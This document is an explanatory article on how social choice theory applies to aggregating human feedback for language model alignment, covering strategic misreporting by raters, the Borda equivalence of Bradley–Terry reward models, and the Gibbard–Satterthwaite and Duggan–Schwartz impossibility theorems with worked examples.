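# Strategic manipulation when stakeholder feedback is aggregated into sets of acceptable model responses

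## What does it mean to turn raters' feedback into a set of acceptable responses?

Strategic manipulation of model feedback means misreporting one's view of a language model's responses to move the model's behaviour toward what one wants. It is a problem in social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one collective decision. Economists and political scientists developed the theory to study elections and committees. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved its best-known result on insincere voting, that almost every method of choosing one winner from three or more options will sometimes let a voter gain by misstating a preference. *Strategic manipulability without resoluteness or shared beliefs* (Duggan and Schwartz, 2000) extended that result to methods that may return several winners.

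Many questions put to language models have more than one acceptable answer, so a developer who consults a large group about such a question may want a set of responses instead of a single best one. People in the group may then wonder which feedback would bring the set closer to their own preferences.

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) starts with the stakeholder population, which is everyone an AI system will affect. Developers can rarely consult all of them, so they query a smaller group. A rater is a stakeholder or annotator whose feedback is aggregated, and a response is a possible model output for a prompt. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes one such exercise, in which about 1,000 people living in 19 countries each ranked four candidate responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts where the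 ideal behaviour was open to dispute. OpenAI's researchers used the rankings and written justifications to propose changes to the Model Spec, the public document that sets out how the company wants its models to behave.

### Rankings, rules and misreports

Raters compare three possible responses to one prompt, a, b and c. A rater's full ranking orders all three from best to worst, with no ties. The notation a≻b≻c means that the rater likes a most and c least. A profile is a list of reports, one from each rater, and an aggregation rule is a function from profiles to outcomes. A resolute rule always returns exactly one response, while a set-valued rule returns a set of one or more responses. Some rules return a lottery, which is a probability distribution over responses.

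Brandt (2010), in *Set-Monotonicity Implies Kelly-Strategyproofness*, illustrates why a rule might return a set with a case in which two people each prefer a different one of two options. A resolute rule, which always returns a single option, has to choose from the two reports alone, so it must favour one of the people or one of the options. A set-valued rule can return both options and leave any final choice to something else.

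A manipulation is a misreport by one rater that yields an outcome this rater truly prefers, with all other reports unchanged. A rule is strategyproof if no rater can ever manipulate it. Conitzer and colleagues illustrate the idea with ratings from 0 to 10. One rater thinks a response deserves a 3 and suspects that two others will give it a 6. If the rater reports honestly, the average is 5. Reporting 0 lowers the average to 4, closer to the 3 the rater believes is right. If the developer took the median instead, the result would be 6 either way, so the rater would gain nothing by exaggerating.

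A rater's ranking of individual responses determines which of two responses they prefer, but it doesn't always determine which of two sets they prefer. A rater who holds b≻a≻c presumably prefers {b} to {a}, but the ranking alone doesn't show where {a, b} fits. Any claim about whether a set-valued rule resists manipulation therefore needs an account of how raters compare sets.

### From comparisons to a tuned model

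Nobody can rank every response a language model might give. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, survey the standard workaround, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The developer shows raters two responses to the same prompt and asks which is better. If raters rank a longer list, the developer often converts the ranking into pairs. The developer then uses the comparisons to train a reward model, which gives each response a numerical score.

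The usual way to fit these scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. If r(y) is the score of response y, the formula sets the probability that a rater prefers y to y′ at

σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities match the recorded comparisons as closely as possible.

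In the last step the developer tunes the language model to produce high-scoring responses without straying too far from its starting point, the base model. If the tuning works perfectly, the new probability of a response y is proportional to

π_base(y) · exp(β · r(y)),

where π_base(y) is its probability under the base model and β is the strength of the tuning. With a large β, even a small gap in reward moves a large share of the model's output, as Halpern and colleagues point out.

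The Bradley–Terry formula treats disagreement among raters as noise around one shared scale. When raters want different things, the resulting score is a compromise between them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) likens the result to a "hidden social welfare function" because the sampling scheme and the fitting method together determine how much each person's wishes count, usually without anyone having decided it. The survey extends the point to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the separate reward model but still fits an implicit difference in reward to the same pooled comparisons.

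### The Borda rule inside the reward model

Social choice theorists have long known this compromise as the Borda rule, which Jean-Charles de Borda put forward in the 18th century. A response earns one point from each rater for every other response it beats in that rater's ranking. With three responses, first place earns 2 points, second place 1 and last place 0. Halpern and colleagues state as a theorem that the Bradley–Terry fit ranks the responses to a prompt exactly by their Borda scores, given unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can assign any score to any response. The theorem's key identity goes back to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results.

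Suppose a response beats a randomly drawn rival 70% of the time in the data, but the current scores predict 60%. Raising its score improves the fit. The scores stop changing only when every response's predicted win rate against a random rival equals its actual win rate. Since a higher score always goes with a higher predicted win rate, the scores must rank responses in the same order as their actual win rates. This is also the Borda ranking, because a win rate against a random rival is a rescaled Borda score.

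In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved the equivalence with the Borda rule for a fit that penalizes extreme scores, assuming the developer samples pairs uniformly. They also concluded that annotators can have an incentive to misreport, because voters under the Borda rule can have one.

Their motivating case shows where such an incentive might come from. A company builds an assistant for college applicants and asks its customers which answers they find helpful. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The reward model learns to give answers that mention the grant lower scores, although they matter a great deal to the minority who need them. Comparisons record which answer a person prefers, but not how much the choice matters to them. A low-income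 student who understood the procedure would therefore have a motive to rank the other answers lower than they deserve.

### Five raters and three responses

For example, suppose three raters hold a≻b≻c and two hold b≻a≻c, where a might be a direct answer, b a more cautious one, and c an evasion that nobody likes. The aggregation rule returns every response with the highest Borda score.

| Reports | Score of a | Score of b | Score of c | Output |
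|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five raters are honest | 8 | 7 | 0 | {a} |
| One minority rater reports b≻c≻a | 7 | 7 | 1 | {a, b} |
| Both minority raters report b≻c≻a | 6 | 7 | 2 | {b} |

The two minority raters already rank b first, so they cannot raise it further, but they can rank a below c. If one of them does this, a point moves from a to c, and a and b tie. If both do, b wins outright, even though three of the five raters still say they prefer a to b. The full change from {a} to {b} takes two raters, so it is not a manipulation by one rater, although each step is a change that one rater makes alone.

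A Bradley–Terry reward model reproduces these outcomes. In the honest profile, c never wins a comparison, so the plain fit has no finite solution because lowering c's score always improves it. Siththaranjan and colleagues' version includes a penalty that makes the solution finite. Their theorem then implies that response a receives the highest reward when everyone is honest, a and b receive equal rewards after one misreport, and b receives the highest reward after two.

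It follows from the tuning formula that if a and b have equal rewards, the tuned model keeps the base model's odds between them, because the factor exp(β · r) is the same for both. Suppose the base model produced a twice as often as b. As β grows, the share of c shrinks toward zero, and the tuned model outputs a about two thirds of the time and b about one third. In this limit, the tuned model behaves like a set-valued rule with a built-in way of picking from the set. The limit is an idealisation, since a real β is finite and leaves every response some probability.

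Whether the misreports succeed also depends on how the developer samples and processes comparisons. If responses enter the comparison pool with unequal frequency, the Borda score weights each rival by that frequency, so burying a beneath c helps only if raters compare the two often enough. Under this definition, one misreport in the example no longer produces a tie once c makes up less than a third of the pool, and a stays on top despite two misreports if c makes up less than a fifth.

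Halpern and colleagues note that many prominent deployments reduce the judgments on each pair to a single majority verdict before fitting the reward model. With this majority labelling, the model ranks responses by the number of majority contests they win, which social choice theorists call the Copeland rule. In the example, a defeats both b and c by at least three votes to two in every row of the table, so the output stays {a} however the two minority raters rank c. Some other profiles are vulnerable, since Brandt lists Copeland's rule among those that raters can manipulate.

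The theorem also differs from practice in assuming that each score can be set freely, whereas a real reward model produces all its scores from the same parameters. Halpern and colleagues report a theorem by Luise Ge and co-authors showing that, when rewards are linear in fixed features of the text, the fitted model can score one response below another even when every rater prefers the first. The Borda equivalence therefore describes only the aggregation step, without the distortion that the reward model's limits add.

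Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, consider strategyproofness less pressing when the number of alternatives is very large and the outcome is a scoring function instead of a single winner. Raters in RLHF see only a small sample of the endless possible prompts and responses, with no guarantee of which rater sees which pair. This argument is reasonable for ordinary annotation work but weaker for an exercise like OpenAI's, where participants ranked all four candidates for a prompt. Small differences in a scoring function can also matter, because tuning converts scores into behaviour and can magnify those differences.

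### Four readings of the set

The output {a, b} can mean different things. Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik (2001), in *Ranking Sets of Objects*, ask how someone who prefers x to y would rank {x}, {x, y} and {y}. They find a defensible interpretation for each of six rankings. Which ranking makes sense depends largely on whether chance picks one member of the set, the person picks one, or the person receives them all. Their distinctions suggest four readings of a set of model responses. The choice of theorem depends on the reading, because a misreport that benefits a rater under one reading can have no benefit, or even harm the rater, under another.

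A later process, such as a product team's decision or a filter, may pick one response from the set without raters knowing the odds. Brandt uses a cautious way of comparing sets that fits this situation, due to the social choice theorist Jerry Kelly. A rater makes a Kelly gain when the set changes and the rater finds every member of the new set at least as good as every member of the old one. The move from {a} to {a, b} is a Kelly gain for a minority rater, because the final response is either a, which the rater would have had anyway, or b, which the rater prefers. Raters can therefore manipulate the Borda rule even when they know nothing about how the final response is picked. The Duggan–Schwartz theorem also applies to this situation, since it places almost no limit on raters' beliefs about how ties are resolved.

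The odds may instead be public. If a language model samples its output, anyone who knew the base model's odds could work out the chance of each response in a tie between a and b. As Barberà and colleagues observe, a person who prefers b to a and maximises expected utility ranks {b} above {a, b} and {a, b} above {a} at any odds that give both responses some chance, so the misreport still benefits the rater. Other comparisons depend on more than how a rater ranks the responses. For example, whether a minority rater prefers a for certain or an even chance of b or c depends on how much better b is than a, and how much worse c is.

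Some developers might choose such odds deliberately. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, call a model distributionally pluralistic if it gives each response with the same probability as a chosen reference population. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give the example of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. If 50% of residents want a broad expansion, 30% want one with exemptions and 20% want to keep current access, the model should give those answers in those proportions.

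A model can also show the whole set at once. Sorensen and colleagues call this aim Overton pluralism, after the Overton window, political scientists' term for the range of ideas the public considers acceptable. They count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. They define a question's Overton window as the set of all its reasonable answers, and an Overton-pluralistic model presents the entire window, either as a list or as one response that combines the answers. To find the window, they suggest polling people on which answers are reasonable and requiring a minimum level of support, so raters' reports would determine which answers enter the set.

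Little work has pursued this aim so far. Wu and Bodhwani's survey of literature up to October 2026 sorted 29 papers by the kind of pluralism they pursue and the population they refer to. Only 4 of the resulting 38 entries concern Overton pluralism. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trained models, including the fairly small Qwen3-8B, to cover several perspectives in a single concise response. The trained models did better than larger models that relied on prompting alone.

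Showing the responses together changes what a rater wants. Barberà and colleagues compare the situation to choosing a committee of variable size. Someone who finds two candidates desirable will prefer having both to having either one, while someone who finds both undesirable may rank the pair below each of them alone. Suppose a minority rater dislikes both a and b, but dislikes a somewhat more. By reporting b≻c≻a, this rater turns {a} into {a, b}. The misreport is a Kelly gain if only one response will eventually be chosen from the set, but a loss if both are shown, because it adds a second unwelcome answer.

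Finally, the set may be a boundary on what the model may say. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates hard rules, which neither users nor developers can override, from defaults, which apply until somebody asks for something else. Hard rules leave a set of permitted responses, and which one a user receives depends largely on what the user requests. How a rater judges the boundary depends on whose requests the rater has in mind. Raters who think of their own use can judge the set by its best member, since they can always ask for it. For a minority rater of this sort, {a, b} is as good as {b}, so the first misreport in the example is enough. Raters who worry about what the model may tell other people will judge the set by its worst member. For a minority rater of this sort, {a, b} is no better than {a}, and nothing improves until both minority raters misreport and a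 drops out of the set.

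## Which impossibility theorems apply when the model gives one answer?

A developer who needs one response instead of a set has to break ties. Suppose that in the five-rater example the developer breaks any tie between a and b in favour of b, the more cautious answer. Honest reports still produce a, but if one minority rater falsely ranks a below c, the resulting tie goes to b. The rater, acting alone, has changed the model's answer to one they prefer, so the misreport is a manipulation.

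Breaking ties in favour of a would make the same misreport fail, but others could still succeed. If three raters held b≻a≻c and two held a≻b≻c, either of the two could obtain a by ranking b below c. According to *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021), the French Academy of Sciences experimented with Borda's method but took it no further because of this weakness. Borda replied, "My scheme is intended for only honest men."

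The other raters can also retaliate. If a majority rater responds to the misreport by reporting a≻c≻b, a leads again by 7 points to 6. If all five raters rank the rival response last, a wins with 6 points, but c, which everyone likes least, comes second with 5 and b comes last with 4. A reward model fitted to these reports would score the evasion above the cautious answer. Raters who expect such moves also have a reason to put their effort into guessing each other's reports instead of judging the responses, which *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* counts as a drawback of manipulable rules in general.

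### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Replacing the Borda rule with a cleverer one does not solve the manipulation problem. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers resolute rules that use no chance and accept any full ranking from any rater. If such a rule is strategyproof and three or more responses are attainable, meaning that each is the output for at least one profile, then the rule is a dictatorship, in which the output is always one particular rater's favourite among the attainable responses. *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977) gives an equivalent statement of this result.

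Avoiding dictatorship in this sense is a weak requirement. A rule that gives all the power to two raters out of a thousand has no dictator, so by the theorem it can be manipulated too.

The theorem guarantees only that some rater could gain by misreporting in some profile. To be sure of gaining, that rater would have to know everyone else's reports, and *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* defends assuming this knowledge as a worst case. But *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (2011) proves that a random misreport by a random voter succeeds with non-negligible probability, unless the rule is close to a dictatorship or close to having only two possible outcomes.

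### Why only a dictatorship survives

*Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem* (Reny, 2001) gives a short proof that starts from a property called monotonicity. If a strategyproof rule returns a, it must still return a after one rater submits a new ranking in which nothing has overtaken a. If it returned b instead, b would have to be below a in the old ranking, because otherwise a rater who truly held that ranking would gain by submitting the new one. Since nothing has overtaken a, b is also below a in the new ranking, so a rater who truly held the new ranking would gain by submitting the old one.

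Monotonicity implies unanimity for attainable responses. If a response is attainable, some profile of rankings makes it the output, and it remains the output when raised to the top of every ranking. So any attainable response is the output whenever everyone ranks it first.

When all raters report a≻c≻b, a wins. If we then move b to the top of one ranking after another, b wins once everyone ranks it first, so some rater's change must switch the result from a to b. We call this rater the pivot. The table shows why the pivot is a dictator when there are three responses.

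| Step | Raters before the pivot | Pivot | Raters after the pivot | Output | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b≻a≻c | a≻b≻c | a≻c≻b | a | The pivot still ranks a above b |
| 2 | b≻a≻c | b≻a≻c | a≻c≻b | b | The pivot tips the result |
| 3 | b≻c≻a | b≻a≻c | c≻a≻b | b | Nothing has overtaken b |
| 4 | b≻c≻a | a≻b≻c | c≻a≻b | a | If b won here, b would also win in step 1 |
| 5 | c≻b≻a | a≻c≻b | c≻a≻b | a | Nothing has overtaken a |
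| 6 | c≻b≻a | a≻c≻b | c≻b≻a | a | b cannot win, because everyone prefers c to b |

In steps 4 and 6, the only change is that some raters swap a and b. This cannot make c the winner. If c won after the swap, then by monotonicity, c would still win when the raters undid it, but c was not winning before the swap. In step 6, b cannot win either. If b won, it would still win after the pivot moved c to the top, even though everyone would then rank c first.

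By step 6, a wins even though everyone except the pivot ranks it last. The other raters can do nothing more to harm a, so a wins whenever the pivot ranks it first. The same reasoning applies to every response, so each has a rater who can make it win by ranking it first. This must be the same rater for every response, because if two raters had this power over different responses, each could rank that response first, and the rule cannot return both.

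Step 6 requires all raters to prefer c to b, which may never happen in a large, varied group. *Strategy-proofness on the Non-Paretian Subdomain* (2015) notes that all earlier proofs relied on such unanimous preferences, but it proves the dictatorship result for strategyproof rules using only profiles without them.

### What each assumption rules out

If the developer fixes the answer in advance, the rule is strategyproof because no report can change the answer. The requirement of at least three attainable responses excludes this case and rules that choose between only two responses.

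The assumption that raters can submit any ranking matters just as much. Suppose the candidate responses differ only in length, and each rater has an ideal length and likes a response less the further it is from that ideal. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. With an odd number of raters, the developer can return the median of the ideal lengths. A rater who wants a response shorter than the median can move it only by claiming to want one longer than the median, which makes the result longer. This rule has no dictator and can return a short, medium or long response. It is no longer guaranteed to prevent manipulation if some raters prefer both very short and very long responses to medium ones.

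Asking stakeholders for something other than a ranking is not a general way to avoid the impossibility theorems, because *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (Gibbard, 1973) proves a broader theorem that covers other forms of feedback.

### Arrow's theorem answers a different question

Writers on human feedback often turn to another impossibility theorem, which the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applies it to RLHF, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* cites Mishra's paper as a source for the social choice concepts that bear on alignment. Arrow's theorem concerns rules that turn a profile into a collective ranking of all the responses. It has three conditions:

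- **Pareto:** if every rater prefers a to b, the collective ranking puts a above b.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the collective order of a and b depends only on how each rater orders those two.
- **Transitivity:** if the collective ranking puts a above b and b above c, it puts a above c.

With three or more responses, only a dictatorship satisfies them all.

In one of Mishra's profiles, 30% of raters hold a≻b≻c, 45% hold b≻c≻a and 25% hold c≻a≻b. Then 55% prefer a to b, 75% prefer b to c, and 70% prefer c to a. Majority voting on each pair satisfies the Pareto and independence conditions, but here it produces a cycle instead of a ranking. The cycle can arise even if every rater is honest. Arrow's theorem is about whether a rule can consistently combine the reports it is given.

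Mishra concludes that no unique voting rule can train a model through RLHF while treating every rater equally, and recommends that developers disclose the rule they use. The recommendation is sensible, but the conclusion is stronger than the theorem supports. The Borda rule treats all raters equally and satisfies Pareto and transitivity, but it violates independence. In the five-rater example, when a minority rater moves c between a and b, a loses its lead even though nobody changes their order of a and b. Mishra also uses Amartya Sen's theorem on the conflict between individual rights and unanimous preferences, which likewise takes the reports as given.

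The Borda rule also shows that a developer could avoid Arrow's impossibility by weakening its independence condition and still give raters a reason to misreport. *Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook on learning from human preferences, describes a weaker condition that the rule satisfies. Under it, the choice between a and b may also depend on how many other responses each rater places between them. Accepting this condition removes the impossibility, but the minority rater can still gain by placing c between b and a, because the condition allows that placement to affect the choice.

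The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that a developer who asks for only one answer, rather than a whole ranking, still faces an impossibility if the rule must also be strategyproof. Bonanno's *Misrepresentation of Preferences* raises the possibility of avoiding the problem this way, since the purpose of voting is usually to make a choice.

Arrow's theorem supports a conclusion about misreporting only with an extra argument, which many proofs of Gibbard–Satterthwaite supply by using a strategyproof rule to build a collective ranking. The ranking places a above b if the rule returns a when both are moved to the top of every rater's ranking, with each rater's order between them unchanged. When the rule is strategyproof and every response is attainable, this collective ranking meets Arrow's conditions, so it has a dictator, who is also the dictator of the original rule. Gibbard's 1973 proof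 relied on Arrow's theorem, as does the computer-checked proof in Nipkow (2026), *Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite*. Reny instead proves the two results in parallel columns, using monotonicity in one where the other uses independence.

### When the model samples its answer

Gibbard–Satterthwaite does not cover rules that allow ties. Gibbard argued that it makes no sense to ask whether such a rule is manipulable without considering how ties are broken. If ties are broken at random, the real outcome is a lottery. A language model that samples its response with known odds also produces a lottery.

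Gibbard assumed that raters maximise expected utility. Each rater gives every response a number, higher for better responses, and judges a lottery by the probability-weighted average of these numbers. A lottery rule is strategyproof if no misreport can raise this average, whichever numbers consistent with their true ranking the rater holds.

Gibbard proved that every strategyproof lottery rule is a mixture of simpler rules, which the developer could reproduce by drawing one of them with fixed odds before looking at any reports. Each simpler rule either depends on one rater alone or confines the outcome to a fixed pair of responses. Gibbard gave these examples:

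- Draw one rater's ballot at random and return the response it ranks first.
- Draw two responses at random and hold a majority vote between them.
- Toss a coin to decide which of these procedures to use.

Gibbard called all of them unattractive. The theorem's force is that anything better is manipulable.

The full version of the theorem includes the easily checked condition that a rater who keeps b in first place cannot change b's probability by reordering the responses below it. If putting c above a made b more likely, a rater who liked b best and thought a only slightly better than c would gain by doing so. Applying this condition to a tuned language model is a derivation from Gibbard's work on voting, and it relies on the idealised Borda fit. In the strongly tuned version of the five-rater example, the tuned model fails the condition because b's probability rose from 0 to about one third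 when the minority rater ranked a below c. That rater gains no matter what numbers they attach to the three responses.

### Random dictatorship and the missing compromise

Most developers would also want the model to respect unanimity, meaning that it never gives b if everyone prefers a to b. Voting on a randomly drawn pair does not ensure this. If all five raters hold a≻b≻c, the draw leaves out a one time in three, and the model then gives b. With three or more responses, the only strategyproof lottery rules that respect unanimity are random dictatorships, a corollary that Gibbard credits to Hugo Sonnenschein. These rules draw one rater, with odds that do not depend on the reports, and return that rater's favourite.

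Random dictatorship is far fairer than ordinary dictatorship when everyone has equal odds of being drawn. In the five-rater example, the model gives response a 60% of the time and response b 40%, and burying a response changes nothing because only first places count. Some distributionally pluralistic models would work the same way. In the earlier example of car-free streets, drawing a resident at random and giving that resident's favourite answer produces the required shares. By Gibbard's theorem, residents with strict rankings could not gain by misreporting under this procedure.

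The protection is more fragile when raters consider some responses equally good. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) shows that no extension of random dictatorship to preferences that allow ties is both efficient and strategyproof, even under a much weaker definition of strategyproofness.

Random dictatorship can also never choose a good compromise. If the evasion c is replaced with d, a direct answer that includes the main cautions, three raters hold a≻d≻b and two hold b≻d≻a. If everyone values their favourite at 1, their least favourite at 0 and d at 0.8, random dictatorship gives each majority rater an expected utility of 0.6 and each minority rater 0.4. Giving d every time would give all five 0.8, but the model never produces d because nobody ranks it first.

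Gibbard used a case of this kind to prove that a strategyproof rule is an ordinary dictatorship if it never returns a lottery that all raters would exchange for another. The developer must therefore either accept that the rule may return such lotteries or let one rater decide. In the example, d is better for everyone only if the majority values it above 0.6 and the minority above 0.4, which rankings alone do not reveal. Asking raters for these numbers would not help, because Aanund Hylland later proved that the random dictatorship result still holds when the rule can use them.

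The loss can be larger with more responses. Suppose raters rank four responses, as in OpenAI's exercise. They divide evenly among three favourites, and all of them put the fourth response in second place. Two thirds of the raters then prefer the fourth response to each of the others, which makes it a Condorcet winner, a response that beats every other in a majority vote. Random dictatorship never returns it, because no rater ranks it first. A majority vote on a randomly drawn pair returns it half the time, because it appears in three of the six possible pairs and wins each vote.

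But even if all raters shared one ranking of the four candidates, the random pair would return their favourite only half the time, their second choice a third of the time and their third choice a sixth of the time. Brandt, Lederer and Romen, in *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes*, note that Gibbard's theorem rules out any strategyproof lottery rule that always selects the Condorcet winner. They study weaker goals, such as guaranteeing this winner a minimum probability and capping the probability of responses that everyone likes less than some other response.

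### Why two responses are a safe case

When only two responses are possible, majority voting is strategyproof, because a false vote can change the result only to the response the rater likes less. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* includes a proof that, with an odd number of raters, majority voting is the only resolute strategyproof rule that treats all raters alike and both responses alike.

This does not protect pairwise comparisons in RLHF from manipulation, because the reward model pools them into scores for many responses. The minority rater in the five-rater example lies about a and c to affect the contest between a and b. The guarantee covers a comparison only if that comparison decides which of the two responses the model will give and influences nothing else.

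A majority vote between two responses can still be manipulated if the raters' reports determine which two reach it. With one rater from each group in Mishra's profile, the three rankings are a≻b≻c, b≻c≻a and c≻a≻b. The developer first holds a majority vote between a and b, then another between the winner and c. If everyone votes honestly, a beats b and then loses to c, the first rater's least favourite. If the first rater instead votes for b over a, b wins both votes, and the first rater gets their second choice. The developer can prevent this by fixing the pair in advance, but whoever chooses the pair can then exclude every other answer.

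## What does the Duggan–Schwartz theorem prove about set-valued outputs?

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers only resolute rules, which always return a single response, so it excludes the Borda rule and most other common voting rules. It also leaves open whether a reasonable rule could avoid manipulation by allowing a rare tie. Duggan and Schwartz resolved most of these cases. They proved that a rule for three or more responses that sometimes returns a tie can be manipulated if every response can appear in the output and the rule picks a single response when the raters almost entirely agree.

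### Ties that nobody can predict

Duggan and Schwartz give two reasons why it isn't enough to treat a rule and its tie-break as one resolute procedure and apply Gibbard–Satterthwaite to that, even though ties are usually broken in the end. First, raters often cannot predict how a tie will break, so those who could gain by misreporting may not know it, even if they know everyone's ranking. Second, the tie-break may be arbitrary, in which case the rule people care about is the one that produced the tie. Their example is the US presidential election of 1824, which was decided by the House of Representatives with a result that surprised some voters more than others.

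Campbell and Kelly, in *A leximin characterization of strategy-proof and non-resolute social choice procedures*, give the example of a piano competition in which one jury picks six finalists and another picks the winner. Members of the first jury don't know what the second jury likes, so they have no sound basis for assigning odds to the finalists. Raters are in much the same position when they help choose a set of acceptable responses from which a product team will later pick one.

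Some earlier theorems allowed ties. Richard Zeckhauser in 1973, Gibbard in 1977 and Allan Feldman in 1980 attached a single lottery to each output, so all raters had to share the same beliefs about how a tie would be broken. This assumption is plausible when ties are broken by a coin toss, but not when a committee decides. Others, including Peter Gärdenfors and Jerry Kelly, counted a change as a gain only when a rater's ranking implies a preference for the new set. They needed further assumptions to prove that manipulation must occur, such as that the rule treats all raters alike and all responses alike.

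Gibbard–Satterthwaite also can't be applied directly by treating each possible set as an option (three responses, for example, form seven non-empty sets). The theorem assumes that raters may rank the options in any order, but Campbell and Kelly point out that no reasonable person who holds w≻x≻y≻z would rank {y, z} above {w, x}. The standard proofs no longer work once such rankings are excluded.

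### The four conditions

Let C be a rule that turns every profile P of full rankings into a non-empty set C(P). P′ is a profile that differs from P only in the ranking of one rater, i. A lottery λ gives every member of C(P) a positive probability, and λ′ does the same for C(P′). A utility function u fits rater i's ranking in P if it gives a higher number to each response the rater likes better. With three or more responses, Duggan and Schwartz proved that no rule meets all four of these conditions:

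| Condition | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Non-manipulability | There are no P, i and P′ such that ∀λ ∀λ′ ∃u: Σ λ′(x)u(x) over C(P′) > Σ λ(x)u(x) over C(P) | No rater has a misreport that could pay whatever the odds within the two sets |
| Citizen sovereignty | ∀x ∃P: x ∈ C(P) | Every response is in the output for some profile |
| No dictator | There is no i such that ∀x ∀P: if i ranks x first, C(P) = {x} | No rater's favourite is always the sole output |
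| Residual resoluteness | If all raters except i submit the same ranking, with x first and y second, and i submits either that ranking or the same one with x and y swapped, then C(P) = {z} for some z | The output is a single response when the raters agree, or when one of them differs only by swapping the top two |

In the five-rater example, residual resoluteness applies when four raters report a≻b≻c and the fifth reports either a≻b≻c or b≻a≻c. The rule must then return a single response, though the condition doesn't specify which.

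The ban on dictators adds almost nothing once a rule allows ties. If there are finitely many responses, a rule that returns a tie for at least one profile cannot have a dictator, because a dictator's favourite would be the sole output for every profile. The other three conditions therefore conflict with one another for such a rule. A resolute rule automatically meets residual resoluteness, and the theorem reduces to Gibbard–Satterthwaite.

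The Borda rule with five raters satisfies every condition of the theorem except non-manipulability. Any of the three responses can win, no rater is a dictator, and when four raters hold a≻b≻c and one holds b≻a≻c, a wins outright by 9 points to 6. The theorem therefore implies that some rater can manipulate the rule in some profile, as the minority rater did by ranking a below c.

Adding responses to the ballot doesn't avoid the theorem either. A developer might ask raters to rank some responses that the model will never give, to gauge how strongly they feel about the rest. Duggan and Schwartz show that their proof still works when the rankings include responses the rule can never return.

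### What counts as a manipulation

The symbols ∀λ ∀λ′ ∃u mean that for every pair of lotteries, there is a utility function, which may depend on the lotteries, under which the rater gains by misreporting. So whatever a rater believes about how ties break, they could gain by misreporting under some utility function consistent with their ranking.

Suppose three raters have the preferences a≻b≻c, b≻c≻a and c≻a≻b, and a rule returns the Condorcet winner, or all three responses if there is none. Honest reports form a majority cycle, so the rule returns {a, b, c}. If the first rater instead reports b≻a≻c, b beats both other responses and the rule returns {b}. The first rater thereby avoids c, their least preferred response, but gives up the chance of getting a, their favorite.

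Suppose this rater values a at 1, b at 0.9 and c at 0. If all three responses are equally likely to win the tie, the tie is worth about 0.63 and {b} is worth 0.9, so the rater gains by misreporting. If the rater instead expects a to win the tie 98% of the time, and b and c 1% each, the tie is worth about 0.99 and reporting honestly is better. But a rater with the same ranking and beliefs who values b at 0.995 would still gain by misreporting. As long as c has some chance of winning, misreporting is better for a rater whose value for b is close enough to 1, so the misreport counts as a manipulation.

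The result depends on the order of the quantifiers. If a single utility function had to work for every pair of lotteries, the misreport would no longer count as manipulation, because whatever value below 1 the rater puts on b, a strong enough belief that a will be chosen makes the tie more attractive. Duggan and Schwartz note that under this stricter test, the rule just described meets all four conditions with three raters and three responses, so the impossibility disappears. Replacing "every lottery" with "some lottery" would make the test too weak. A rater could then count as manipulating without changing the output, by imagining bad odds for {a, b} before the misreport and good odds after it.

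An equivalent but much simpler test counts a misreport as a manipulation exactly when it benefits an optimist, who judges a set by its best member, or a pessimist, who judges it by its worst. Ianovski (2016), in *Two statements of the Duggan-Schwartz theorem*, shows why the tests are equivalent by constructing utilities for each case. A slightly simpler construction follows.

- **An optimist's gain:** the best member of the new set, y, is better than everything in the honest set. Suppose the rater gives y a chance of δ. Let everything worse than y have a utility between 0 and 1, and let y have a utility of 2/δ. The new set is then worth at least 2 and the honest set at most 1.
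- **A pessimist's gain:** the worst member of the honest set, z, is worse than everything in the new set. Suppose the rater gives z a chance of ε. Let everything better than z in the two sets have a utility between 0 and 1, and let z have a utility of −1/ε. The honest set is then worth at most −ε, and the new set at least 0.

Conversely, suppose a misreport helps neither an optimist nor a pessimist. Ianovski considers a rater who expects the best member of any set half the time and the worst member the other half. The misreport improves neither the best member nor the worst, so it cannot improve their average, whatever the rater's utilities. With these beliefs, the misreport never benefits the rater, so it fails the test.

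These constructions can require extreme preferences. If the rater gives y a 1% chance, the optimist's utility for y is 200, while every worse response has a utility between 0 and 1. The theorem proves that somebody with the right ranking could gain by lying, but most actual raters may have milder preferences and no reason to lie.

In the five-rater example, the change from {a} to {a, b} benefits the minority rater at any odds, so no such extremes are necessary. An optimist gains because the best member improves from a to b, while a pessimist is indifferent because a is the worst member of both sets. A gain for either is enough to count as manipulation. When the other minority rater also misreports and the output shrinks from {a, b} to {b}, only the pessimist gains.

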